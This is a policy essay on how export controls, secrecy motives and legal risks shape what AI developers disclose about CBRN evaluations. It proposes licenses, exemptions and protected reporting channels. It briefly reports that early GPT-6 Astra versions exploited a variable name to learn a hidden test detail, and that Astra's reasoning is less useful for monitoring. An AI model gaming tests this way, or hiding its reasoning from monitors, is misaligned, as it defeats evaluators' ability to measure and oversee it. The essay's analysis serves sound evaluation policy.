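Some tests use data that belong to others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests based on unpublished laboratory data from academic researchers and from Velocity Bio, a company that runs experiments for drug discovery. OpenAI may have no right to publish those data, even if export rules allow it. OpenAI may also have reason to protect its own methods for drawing out a model's abilities, since they could be used to improve a product.

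Publishing test questions can also ruin the test. If the questions are online, later models may learn the answers in training, and a high score would no longer show that a model can solve the problems. Developers therefore have a scientific reason to keep even harmless questions private.

Fear of helping attackers is harder to separate from export law, because both are reasons to withhold the same hazardous content. A virologist who refuses to publish a model's best answer about a pathogen may never have heard of the EAR. But if the EAR also controls that answer, an outsider can't tell whether her judgment or the law kept it private.

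A bad result can also embarrass a company, and an injured person's lawyers may later use it in court. But companies publish some embarrassing results. OpenAI reports that early versions of Astra learned a hidden detail of one biological test from the name of a variable in the software, and that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Companies also have legal worries besides export control, including antitrust law and freedom-of-information requests.

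We can roughly separate these causes by looking at what reports omit. Export law may explain why a report omits an answer key, but not why it omits the number of graders, which can be shared without an export license. As Gupta and colleagues note, McCaslin and colleagues found that no model report met all their criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. Many of those criteria ask for ordinary facts about method. Much of the detail is therefore probably missing for other reasons, although a cautious lawyer may tell a company to leave out more than the law requires.

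### The political cost of a candid finding

A developer may also fear that officials will respond to bad news by restricting its product. Some commentators thought this happened to Anthropic in June 2026, when a Commerce Department directive led it to disable its two newest models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay warning that its latest model posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity, the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. He wrote that biological risks might soon follow, and urged the government to do more. Mint's *Did Dario Amodei's own AI warnings hand US Govt the justification* suggests the warnings may have helped bring about the order. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks such warnings are exaggerated, was sure they had, writing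 that "one reaps what one sows."

There is little evidence that officials used Anthropic's warnings to argue for the controls. Mint doesn't quote any official who relied on Amodei's essay, and Lutnick's letter instead cited the risk from foreign military intelligence. The essay also argued for regulation rather than reporting test results, so even if it had influenced officials, a company could avoid the same trouble by publishing its findings without asking for regulation.

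News reports from the time support two other explanations. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) traces the order to the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5. Amazon shared the report with Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the issue with US officials on the day of the order. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior administration official blamed Anthropic's response to concerns about the model's vulnerabilities. Both explanations could be true, since the report could have started a dispute that Anthropic's response made worse. Both rely on unnamed sources, and the official had an interest in defending the order.

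If Amazon's report led to the order, evaluators have more reason to worry than if Amodei's essay had led to it, because finding such weaknesses is their job. Amazon followed normal good practice by telling Anthropic first, and Anthropic still lost the use of both models. According to The Irish Times, it had 90 minutes to comply. Helen Toner, CSET's executive director, said the government should expect models from OpenAI and Google, which the order did not cover, to have similar capabilities. If she is right, the difference may have been that someone had found a weakness in Anthropic's models and talked to officials about it. A rival might conclude that it is safer not to look for weaknesses, or not to write them down.

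A rival could also draw the opposite conclusion from the official's account, that a company should report a weakness promptly and fix it without arguing. Anthropic also kept publishing. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out on July 24, less than four weeks after the government lifted the restrictions, and another for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 followed on September 1. This suggests that the political consequences were bearable, though the later cards may have been less frank than they would have been without the dispute.

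The episode concerned cybersecurity, so it is only indirect evidence about CBRN findings. It also makes political and legal causes harder to separate, because the restriction was an export license requirement. A company that hides a weakness to avoid another such requirement is reacting to export law, even if the law would have let it share the finding.

### What recent system cards disclose

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra discloses a lot about biology. OpenAI treats the model as "High" in its biological and chemical category, meaning it might give novices meaningful help creating known severe threats. It does not treat the model as "Critical", the level at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the engineering work without human intervention. Four tests of practical laboratory knowledge informed the High rating.

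| Subject of the test | Questions | Threshold, based on experts' scores | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in writing | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in protocols that are not online | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

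The last column counts refusals as successes because a model with safety training may refuse a question it could have answered. By that count, Astra passed three of the four thresholds. OpenAI cautions that two of those three tests may no longer distinguish between strong models because they have become too easy. To check for the Critical level, OpenAI used four other tests, all of biological design, and Astra stayed below the threshold on each.

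Outsiders therefore get the conclusion, the scores, the thresholds and a fair amount of the method, but not all the questions and answers. OpenAI has not published the 60-question test, which it wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The questions cover every stage of creating a biological threat, so there are probably safety reasons to withhold at least some of them, and export law might apply to some of the answers. But OpenAI's account of these tests does not mention export law, and the benefit it mentions is the scientific one that the test is "uncontaminated", meaning that models have not seen it in training.

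Some results may be absent because OpenAI never ran the tests, rather than because the government suppressed them. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it concentrates on biological tests and uses them to rate both. Its capability ratings for Astra also have no category for radiological or nuclear weapons.

Like their predecessors, Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic explains that the safeguards on the public version are meant to block certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology, so readers can tell that the company takes the underlying model's biological abilities seriously. Anthropic's first Risk Report under the current version of its safety policy lists one appendix only as "Appendix redacted". It comes between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security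 of model weights, which might suggest a security reason for the redaction, but its position is weak evidence and the label gives no reason.

Google's older report on Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, contains a similar kind of conclusion. Google judged that the model gave accurate and occasionally usable information about CBRN weapons, but that its instructions were generally not new, complete or detailed enough to significantly help attackers with low or medium resources. The model therefore did not reach Google's threshold for concern.

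All three developers are willing to publish conclusions. One would expect this if export law restricted only the hazardous content, but also if the law had no effect and the companies were just being careful. If a company doesn't mention export law, that is only weak evidence that the law played no part, since naming the law could tip off an attacker.

### How scientists and lawyers filtered the WMDP benchmark

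One project did name export law as a reason for withholding test questions. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public set of multiple-choice questions that approximate dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The first version had 4,157 questions, though a later count gives 3,668. The team wanted a test that everyone could use because they thought developers' private tests limited research into making models safer.

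The benchmark is designed to avoid the most hazardous content. Its questions cover knowledge that comes before making a weapon, is closely related to it or forms one component of it, rather than how to make one. Ignorance of these subjects probably prevents a model from helping much with a weapon, but a model that knows them may still be unable to put the steps together. The benchmark's developers also omitted some subjects from the start because they considered them too sensitive.

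The team then removed any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team assess whether publication would comply with the ITAR and the EAR.

Li and colleagues removed 122 sensitive biology questions, but they don't say how many, if any, they removed on the lawyers' advice. They say they removed sensitive information to comply with export controls and to reduce the risk that malicious actors would misuse the benchmark, without separating the two reasons. Even a count of the lawyers' removals would be hard to interpret, because the lawyers saw only what the scientists had been willing to publish. If the lawyers objected to few questions, the law might be lenient, or the scientists might already have removed everything it controlled.

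The team kept the removed, more dangerous questions as a private test of whether making a model forget the public material also made it worse at answering them. They report that models with lower scores on the public benchmark were also less capable of helping with malicious use. If that holds for newer models, outsiders may lose less than it seems when a developer withholds its most hazardous questions.

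The project also fits the illustrative calculation. A benchmark is of little value to its authors unless other people use it, and these authors had already spent more than $200,000 on the questions, so they had a strong reason to pay for legal advice. A company that writes a similar test for its own product can use it privately, so it has much less reason to pay lawyers to clear it for publication.

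### Uplift studies that reached publication

Researchers have also published studies of how much AI models help people. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants carried out harmless tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled the work of reconstructing a virus.

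Only 5.2 percent of the people with AI models and 6.6 percent of those without completed the core tasks, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The group with AI models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. The participants used models from mid-2025, so the result is a poor guide to how much a model such as Astra could help.

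The researchers registered their plan in advance, which would have made it awkward to abandon an unwelcome result. Export law was also only a small obstacle to publication, since harmless tasks produce little or no controlled information. The law could still have influenced the choice of those tasks without delaying publication.

Amazon's uplift study is a better test of whether companies will publish bad news, because it found that the model gave material help with radiological plans. Gupta and colleagues also report that some plans written with the model's help were rated equivalent to an expert's for the quality of their instructions. Participants in the biological group had taken at least one college course in a relevant subject but had no degree in it.

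But by the time the paper appeared, Amazon said it had fixed the problem behind the worst finding. A finding about a fixed problem is easier to publish than one about a weakness still present in a product that customers are using. Neither study shows how often a company's lawyers stop a report, because outsiders see only the reports that the lawyers allow.

### How to isolate the effect of the law

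All this evidence is limited because the legal risk rises and falls with the danger of the information, and often with its commercial value. To isolate the effect of the law, researchers would need cases where the legal risk changes but the other reasons for secrecy stay the same.

Ricin allows one such comparison, because an American company needs a license to share production information about it with a Canadian or British tester, but doesn't need one for most other listed toxins. Concerns about trade secrets and misuse should be about as strong for ricin as for a similarly dangerous toxin. Researchers could ask developers what proportion of their findings about each toxin they had shared with testers in those countries. If the proportion was much lower for ricin, the license requirement would be the likely cause. Companies might also be more cautious about ricin because it is notorious.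 Researchers could check for this by looking at how freely the companies shared the same findings with American testers, which requires no license.

Changes in immigration status offer another way to test whether the law keeps findings private. When a foreign virologist gets a green card, she no longer needs an export license to read a toxin transcript, but she is as trustworthy as before and the transcript is just as dangerous. A company could compare how many controlled transcripts she could read in the months before and after. A large increase would show that the law had been keeping findings from her, though not whether the tests had been worse without her.

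Companies could also record who objected each time they decided not to share a finding, and whether they would have shared it if the export rules had allowed it. They would have to do this at the time of the decision, because people may later blame the law rather than admit they were protecting a trade secret. An independent auditor could read these records and publish only the totals. If lawyers were the only objectors in 40 percent of cases, the law would be a major reason findings stay private. If safety staff had also objected in nearly every case, changing the law would lead companies to share few more findings.

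An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could give export lawyers descriptions of the same transcript and recipient, and randomly vary one legal fact, such as whether BIS had confirmed that ordinary safety testing does not count as support for a weapons program. They could compare how often the lawyers advised against the transfer and how many hours each review took. Because no client's money would be at risk, the lawyers might be less cautious than when giving real advice.

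## Licenses, guidance and exemptions for safety testing

A developer can reduce its own legal delays now, before anyone has measured how much the law deters people from sharing findings. The delays do the most damage when a company starts asking legal questions only after a transcript exists and a foreign colleague is waiting to read it. The company can settle many of those questions earlier under current rules.

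### What a developer can do now

The first step is classification, which means deciding which entry on the control lists, if any, covers the information. Companies usually do this themselves. A company that is unsure how its information is classified under the EAR can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which has to answer within 14 calendar days under *§ 750.2 Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions*. The company proposes a classification in its request or, if it can't, explains what is ambiguous.

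The process suits hardware better than transcripts. In its tips for applicants, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks for a model or part number and notes that the control on most technology depends on the hardware it would produce. A developer would instead have to name the toxin and explain which parts of the transcript concern its development, production or use. The developer could not do this for thousands of transcripts, but it could submit a few typical ones from an older model before the next evaluation begins and use the answers as a guide to the rest.

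A company that is unsure how a rule applies can request an advisory opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which must respond within 30 days. BIS accepts questions about whether a transaction needs a license, whether the agency is likely to grant one and how a particular provision applies. A developer could describe its testing program and ask whether section 744.6, the ban on supporting weapons programs, covers it. This may be the quickest way for a single company to get a written answer, but the company then has to accept the answer even if it is unfavorable.

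The Bureau of Industry and Security (2010) has warned exporters that neither reply settles whether the ITAR apply. A company that is unsure whether they cover a transcript about a modified pathogen should therefore ask DDTC first, through a procedure called commodity jurisdiction.

While the test runs, the company can keep scores, grading statistics and conclusions in one file, and questions, answers and corrections in another. It needs no permission to do this, and it can usually send the first file to foreign colleagues immediately. The separation fails if a grader explains in the score sheet why an answer was wrong and what would have been right, because that puts hazardous content into the file meant for sharing.

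The company's technology control plan, which limits who can see controlled information, has to cover the model as well as the second file. Just Security points out that a model still in development may be more capable than the public version and lack its safeguards, so a foreign engineer could receive controlled information just by using it at work. In an evaluation, the company might allow only certain accounts to open sessions on weaponized agents. If a controlled answer appeared unexpectedly in another session, the tester would stop, close any shared screen and call the export control officer. The logs of these sessions will contain the dangerous answers, so they need the same protection as the transcripts.

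The company then checks whether the recipient's country or an existing exception removes the need for a license. If not, it can apply for a multi-year authorization for named people. An authorization limited to one model's answers about one toxin might be useless within months. Broader wording, such as "answers about producing listed toxins", would cover the next three models but give officials more reason to hesitate. The company can also name a few more specialists than it expects to need, in case someone leaves.

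| Step | Who decides | Official time | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification under the EAR | The company, or BIS on request | 14 days | Whether the ITAR apply instead |
| Advisory opinion | BIS | 30 days | Whether the ITAR apply, and whether the answer still holds if the facts change |
| Commodity jurisdiction | DDTC | Preliminary response in 10 working days; the applicant may ask for faster handling after 45 days | When the final ruling will come |
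| Separate files and a technology control plan | The company | None | Whether officials would divide the material in the same way |
| Use of an exception | The company | None | Whether the company has read the conditions correctly |
| BIS license | BIS, usually after consulting other agencies | 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president | How long the clock stops while officials wait for information |
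| DDTC license | DDTC, often after consulting the Defense Department | A 60-day target, with exceptions for national security | Whether one of those exceptions applies |

These times add up if a company takes the steps in order. If DDTC needs 45 days to rule that a transcript falls under the EAR, and BIS then takes the full 14 days it is allowed to classify it and the full 90 to decide on a license, the foreign specialist must wait 149 days to read the transcript. A developer that begins the process when it starts training a model may have that much time, but an outside tester with a week's access does not.

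### Official guidance and faster decisions

Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and DDTC to issue guidance specific to AI biosecurity evaluations. It would confirm that genuine evaluations serve national security, explain which kinds of license to use, and state that section 744.6 does not require a license for testing.

The statement about section 744.6 is the easiest of these to justify. BIS could make it without changing any regulation, and it would help American testers as well as foreign ones, since the section restricts US persons. It would weaken the controls very little, because knowingly helping a weapons program would still be illegal. It would reassure testers, but the license requirements for sharing controlled transcripts with foreign specialists would stay the same.

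BIS guidance on good-faith testing would be more useful if it included worked examples. If BIS wrote only that such testing is lawful, a cautious lawyer would still ask whether her client's test qualified. One example might describe a virologist who corrects a model's answers for the engineers repairing it, and another an academic who tests a downloadable model without its developer's knowledge. BIS could also say which facts would change its conclusion, such as a recipient who won't explain why he wants the corrections.

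A promise not to enforce the rule against testers would be a poor substitute. BIS made a similar promise about the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, and a year later it had to explain that a November 2023 license requirement for advanced chips still applied. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* describes "industry-wide confusion" about the policy that could have led companies to violate the 2023 requirement by accident. Testers who relied on a similar promise might still be breaking the rule, and a later administration could decide to pursue them.

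Bloomfield and colleagues also ask for expedited review with guaranteed response times. A ten-day limit would fit within a four-week evaluation, but not within a week of outside testing. The rule would also have to specify what happens when an agency misses the deadline. Automatic approval would be reckless for information about weaponized pathogens, so it would be better to send late cases to a named senior official who has to decide within a few days. The agencies would also need staff who can understand a virology transcript, because otherwise officials facing a deadline may refuse the difficult applications.

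### Standing permission for a class of transfers

Even with faster licensing, each new person or subject would still need an application. The general authorizations that OpenAI requested would avoid this by permitting a class of transfers in advance. Lehane attached only one clear condition, that the personnel be vetted, and did not say who would vet them.

The next item in his letter is more careful. OpenAI asked the White House to have the Justice Department grant immunity to "responsible AI companies" that test whether their models will produce child sexual abuse material. The companies would run the tests under strict containment, following protocols cleared by a specialist office in the department or a similarly reputable body. Weapons testing poses a similar problem, since it can also generate material that the law forbids people to share. If OpenAI had proposed the same arrangement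 for weapons testing, with an expert body approving the protocol, officials would have had something much closer to a rule they could adopt.

The Commerce Department can exempt a group of people without licensing each person separately. It did so in its second letter to Anthropic in June 2026, which exempted trusted partners and foreign employees, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

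The letter has two faults as a model for safety testing. It relaxed a restriction that the department had imposed on one company two weeks earlier, which is easier than relaxing a general rule about weapons information. It was also private, so other developers could not learn what made a partner trustworthy and apply on the same terms.

Bloomfield and colleagues prefer a published exception to the EAR with a matching exemption in the ITAR. Approved organizations could then work with foreign specialists without applying for a license for each one. They suggest limiting both to people from low-risk countries and requiring security protocols, personnel screening, records and periodic audits.

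### What the agencies did in 2026

Neither BIS nor DDTC appears to have adopted any of these proposals by December 1, 2026, about a year after Bloomfield and colleagues published theirs. BIS issued guidance on May 31 about exports of advanced computing equipment and a rule on November 19 about chips and data centers. Holland & Knight reports that the rule also abolished a license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. That exception was for chips and model weights, so its removal does not hurt evaluators.

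On October 1, DDTC proposed wide revisions to the ITAR and took comments until November 30. National Law Review's *Proposed Rule on Broad Revisions to ITAR and its U.S. Munitions List* mentions only one new license exemption, for foreign military equipment sent out of the United States for repair or similar servicing. But DDTC also proposed a clearer boundary between technical data and general descriptions, which could help a company that wants to share its conclusions.

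The present rule excludes "basic marketing information on function or purpose" and general system descriptions. That wording suits a brochure for a radar set, so a lawyer may hesitate to apply it to a summary of what a model said about a pathogen. According to Mondaq's *Department Of State Proposes Targeted ITAR And USML Decontrols*, the proposed section would exclude unclassified descriptions of what an item does, if they don't explain how it does it, and descriptions of performance that don't convey requirements or specifications. Under that test, a company could be fairly confident in telling a foreign colleague that a model had helped with storing a weaponized agent, but not in explaining how to store one.

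The change would not help specialists who need to read the answers, and it may take a long time. The law firm Miller Canfield, in the National Law Review, gives a working estimate of late 2027 to 2028 for the final rule and thinks it could be delayed into 2029.

### Terms for a workable exemption

The criteria that Bloomfield and colleagues suggest leave most of the details open. One way to fill them in would be as follows.

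| Element | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Organizations | Developers, outside testers and universities whose security plans CAISI has approved against published criteria |
| Countries | Automatic eligibility for citizens of Australia Group members; individual approval for most others; no eligibility for countries to which DDTC generally denies exports |
| People | Named individuals whom the organization has screened, taking account of every citizenship they hold |
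| Information | Unclassified questions, answers, corrections and safeguard failures that someone needs to see in order to test or repair an AI model |
| Security | Reading only on monitored systems, with no copies to take away |
| Records | A log of who opened which file and why, kept for five years |
| Audits | A yearly independent audit, in proportion to the amount of material, and government inspection on request |
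| Loss of protection | Suspension for deliberate or concealed breaches; no retroactive loss for honest mistakes that the organization reports promptly |
| Expiry | Three years, unless the agencies renew it |

The definition of covered information departs most from current practice. A license usually defines the information by subject, so unexpected output from a model may fall outside the license. Defining it by purpose would let a microbiologist continue testing that same afternoon if the model's output moved from one biological agent to another. The company would then have to show that each person who read a file needed it for the test, which is one reason for the log.

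The lawyers who decide whether anyone uses the exemption will care about the term on loss of protection. If one missing log entry could turn two years of lawful transfers into violations, they would advise clients to keep applying for licenses. But organizations that hide a breach should lose protection at once, because the government would be relying on them to monitor their own compliance.

An expiry date would force officials to review how the exemption had worked. OpenAI recommended periodic review and sunset clauses for new federal AI regulations, so it would find it hard to object to them in a rule that benefits it.

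BIS and DDTC can't authorize all CBRN testing of AI systems on their own. OpenAI asked the White House to have the two agencies authorize this testing, and Bloomfield and colleagues want them to handle nuclear evaluations as well. But the Energy Department controls unclassified assistance with enrichment and reprocessing under Part 810, and a separate statute governs Restricted Data. The Energy Department would have to issue a parallel authorization for unclassified nuclear technology, and no exemption of this kind should cover Restricted Data.

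Suppose these terms were in force, and a developer wanted help from a British toxin specialist at a testing firm in London. She could already read most toxin transcripts without a license. The exemption would also cover ricin and weaponized agents, so she would no longer have to leave the session when they came up. She would read the answers and write her corrections on the developer's system. British law might still require a license for the corrections, because she would be sending them from London to California. An American exemption can't waive that requirement, so the two governments would need to act together, or she would have to travel.

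A South African virologist in California is a harder case because South Africa does not belong to the Australia Group. If the exemption covered only a fixed list of low-risk countries, she might be excluded even after ten years at an American university. Individual approval would let officials consider her record, and it should remain valid if a second developer hires her. Screening can't remove every risk, since a foreign government may put pressure on a person of good character through her family. That is a reason to exclude nationals of some countries, such as Iran, from individual approval, but a weak reason to exclude South Africans.

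The draft fits a small academic team worst. For example, a professor, a British postdoctoral researcher and a Brazilian graduate student who want to test open-weight models might have no developer to sponsor them, no monitored computer system and no money for an audit. The ITAR exemption for full-time university employees might cover the postdoctoral researcher but probably not the student. Yet their work could be valuable, since many leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that US government evaluators judged one of these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. An exemption only for developers and their contractors would leave out independent tests of models that nobody can withdraw once they are released.

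CAISI or a national laboratory could solve most of this by running a shared facility with secure computers, logs and an export control officer. The professor's team would run its questions there and take only the scores away. The facility would need a budget, and the team would lose some independence by working under government oversight. The Brazilian student would still need individual approval.

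### Leaks and the advantage to large companies

A broad exemption could let weapons information reach the people the controls are meant to stop. Under a license, an official considers the recipient before the transfer, whereas an exemption leaves that decision to the company, which has a commercial interest in releasing its product. A foreign intelligence service that learned of the exemption would have an obvious reason to place someone at a testing firm, where one employee might read dangerous answers from several developers' systems. Investigators could use the logs afterwards, but they couldn't recover what the employee had memorized.

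Supporters of the exemption can reply that export law requires no screening for citizens and permanent residents. An American contractor hired last week may read the same transcript without a license, a background check or a log. A foreign specialist under the exemption would face stricter conditions than the contractor, and the monitoring could cover both. This is a good answer to the claim that the exemption would create a new kind of danger, but it is less persuasive about punishment, because American prosecutors may be unable to reach a foreign specialist who goes home.

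The agencies might reasonably keep requiring individual licenses for complete, expert-corrected instructions for a weaponized agent, because few people need to read them and a leak could do enormous harm. However, the exemption would then exclude the material to which Bloomfield and colleagues' complaint applies most strongly. A standing authorization for a small number of named specialists would reduce this problem, provided the company applied for it early.

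The concern that licensing would favor large companies is also well founded. Secure systems, screening and yearly audits cost a company with a thousand employees little compared with its revenue, but they could use up a five-person testing group's entire budget. Smaller groups might then become subcontractors of the companies they are supposed to check. Published criteria, portable approvals, a shared facility and audits scaled to the sensitivity of the material would help. Even with these measures, independent testers would still need the developer's consent to see a closed model.

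### Evaluators and auditors inside the companies

More outsiders may soon need such permissions. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies embed third-party evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Chief executive Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Signing the accord does not exempt anyone from a license requirement.

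An embedded evaluator may attend meetings, watch unreleased models at work and read internal reports all year, so she is likely to come across controlled information at unpredictable times. If she is a foreign person, applying for a license each time would be unworkable, and excluding her from every sensitive discussion would defeat the purpose of embedding her. Because of her long stay, a multi-year authorization is much more practical for her than for a tester who visits for a week.

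An auditor can do part of the job without controlled information, such as checking that the company ran the tests it described and that the scores in its report match its records. But to judge whether a model's answers about a toxin fell below the threshold, someone on the audit team has to read those answers. Large audit firms employ people of many nationalities and often move them between clients. The developer should therefore find out who will be on the team before it signs the contract, and apply then for any authorizations they need, months before anyone has to read a transcript.

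## Protected channels for reporting to governments and other developers

A developer with every export license it needs may still withhold a finding, because permission to share it doesn't settle what the recipient may do with it or protect the developer from other legal claims. For example, a developer needs no license to show an American official at CAISI a transcript about a toxin. But the official's agency might have to release the transcript to a journalist, or might pass it to BIS, whose enforcement staff could ask which foreign employees had read it. A victim's lawyers might demand it years later. If the developer also warns its rivals, a competitor left out of the exchange could complain of collusion.

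### What a company fears after it shares

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. It exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court read that exemption broadly in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A developer's unpublished test results would probably qualify. An academic's transcript is less likely to, because the academic may have no commercial interest in it. A statute that names the information and orders agencies to withhold it would remove most of the doubt, which is why Lehane asked for one covering sensitive technical data that companies give CAISI. Until Congress passes such a law, a company can let officials read a transcript on the company's own computers. The Act covers records that an agency holds, so it normally doesn't reach a file that never leaves the company, though it does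 reach the officials' notes.

Companies also fear that a regulator will use the finding against them. CAISI doesn't regulate anyone, but it belongs to the same department as BIS, and no general rule stops either from telling the other what it learns. The directive of June 2026, which followed Amazon's report on Fable 5, can only have increased this fear. Congress can forbid agencies from basing rules or penalties on voluntary reports. A company that suspects it has made an illegal export should also report to BIS directly, because telling CAISI does not qualify it for a reduced penalty under BIS's policy.

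The main litigation risk for a company that gives a report to the government is losing legal privilege over it. A statute can preserve the privilege, keep the report out of evidence, and bar claims over the act of sharing, for example if a rival leaks a technique and an attacker uses it. A victim could still sue over the release of a dangerous model and prove the case from other records.

Antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Two developers that share a method of bypassing their safeguards so that both can block it are unlikely to violate it. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission took that view of properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information. The risk grows if the companies also discuss release dates, or agree not to launch a model until all of them have fixed the flaw. That agreement might protect the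 public, but it would also delay competing products. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. A favorable answer does not bind private plaintiffs, though an exemption from Congress would.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress addressed all four fears in cybersecurity with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), which covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The U.S. Code (2024) defines an indicator as information needed to describe or identify things like malicious reconnaissance of a network or a method of defeating a security control. A defensive measure might be a filter that blocks an attack. The threat must be an action "on or through an information system" that may harm the system or its data, according to the U.S. Code (2020).

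When companies share this information, the act exempts it from the Freedom of Information Act, limits their liability and preserves legal privileges, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains. The act also exempts indicators shared with state and local governments from those governments' open-records laws, according to its text on GovInfo, the federal government's publishing site.

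The protection against regulators is narrower. Federal, state and local authorities may not use the information to regulate a company's "lawful activities", which gives little protection to a company that has broken the law. Under an exception in the U.S. Code, regulators with specific authority over cybersecurity threats may still use the information.

Competitors may exchange indicators without violating antitrust law, but PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §1507* notes that the act does not permit price-fixing or dividing up markets. Taking part is voluntary. Agencies can't make a grant or contract conditional on sharing, and a company is not liable for declining to take part.

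It is unclear how much sharing these protections caused. The law firm Wiley Rein argues in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) that companies shared more over the act's first decade and often relied on it. Its main example is the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications networks. Companies worked with the FBI to contain the intruders, and the results were shared with 80 other countries. But the firm, which advises companies on the act, does not show that companies would have cooperated less without it. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of indicators passing through the government's automated sharing program fell by more than 90 percent between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major federal contributor withdrew. The legal protections did not change in those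 years, so they were not enough to prevent the decline.

Congress wrote the act to last ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown. Computer Weekly reports that the effect on sharing "appears to have been limited". The act may therefore matter less than its supporters claim, but the lapse was only a rough test because it lasted six weeks, companies had reason to expect a renewal, and many had contracts that still governed their exchanges.

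Congress has since extended the act only for short periods. It revived the act on November 12 until January 30, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). The act lapsed again for a few days before a law signed on February 3 renewed it retroactively through September. A stopgap funding bill then extended it to December 11. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and has free speech concerns, as the obstacle to a longer renewal.

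The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reports that negotiators were discussing another stopgap into late March in early December. It might also extend the act, as earlier ones did. The act still protects information that companies shared before it expired, so a lapse mainly threatens those that share during the gap, including any developer that happens to make an urgent finding then.

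### Which parts would suit weapons-relevant findings

The act probably covers almost no CBRN findings. A transcript of a model discussing a toxin does not describe an attack on a computer system. A technique for getting past a model's refusals is a closer case, because it resembles a method of defeating a security control. But the act defines security controls as protections for an information system and its data, whereas a filter on weapons questions protects people outside the system. To cover CBRN findings, Congress would have to write a new law, which could borrow only some of the act's provisions.

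| Part of the 2015 act | Would it suit CBRN findings? |
|---|---|
| Definition of covered information | No. The law would have to name test results, transcripts and safeguard failures |
| Exemption from freedom-of-information laws | Yes |
| Limit on use by regulators | Partly. Officials must be able to act if a report shows that a model on the market is dangerous |
| Preservation of legal privilege | Yes |
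| Bar on lawsuits over sharing | Yes for reports to the government. For other recipients, only if the company has checked who they are and how they store the material |
| Antitrust exemption | Yes for safeguard failures and repairs, but not for prices or release dates |
| Permission to share regardless of other laws | No, if the information is controlled or classified |

The permission in the last row is one of the act's most valuable features for cybersecurity. Wiley Rein calls it critical because a company that may share regardless of other laws doesn't have to check each of them for a conflict. In a law on CBRN findings, the same wording could allow a company to send a working toxin protocol to a private firm abroad without a license. Congress could avoid this by limiting the permission to reports to named federal offices. The export rules, and any authorizations under them, would still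 govern sharing with anyone else. Even with this permission, a federal office could not pass classified comments back to a developer's uncleared engineers.

Cyber indicators also become more useful as more companies receive them. If a thousand companies know the address of a malicious server, they can all block it. The House bill would require the government to be able to share such information in real time. Giving a thousand companies an accurate weapons protocol would be dangerous, because no software patch can make the protocol harmless. A protected channel for CBRN findings could distribute warnings and fixes widely, but it would have to restrict the dangerous answers to the few people who need them.

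### Existing channels

CAISI is probably the best federal channel for a CBRN finding, because it already works with developers to test models for biological risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, that give the government access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not include every leading developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. A confidentiality clause can restrict what CAISI's staff disclose, but it can't override the public's rights under the Freedom of Information Act. A contract with CAISI also doesn't waive any license that a foreign institute may need before it joins a test.

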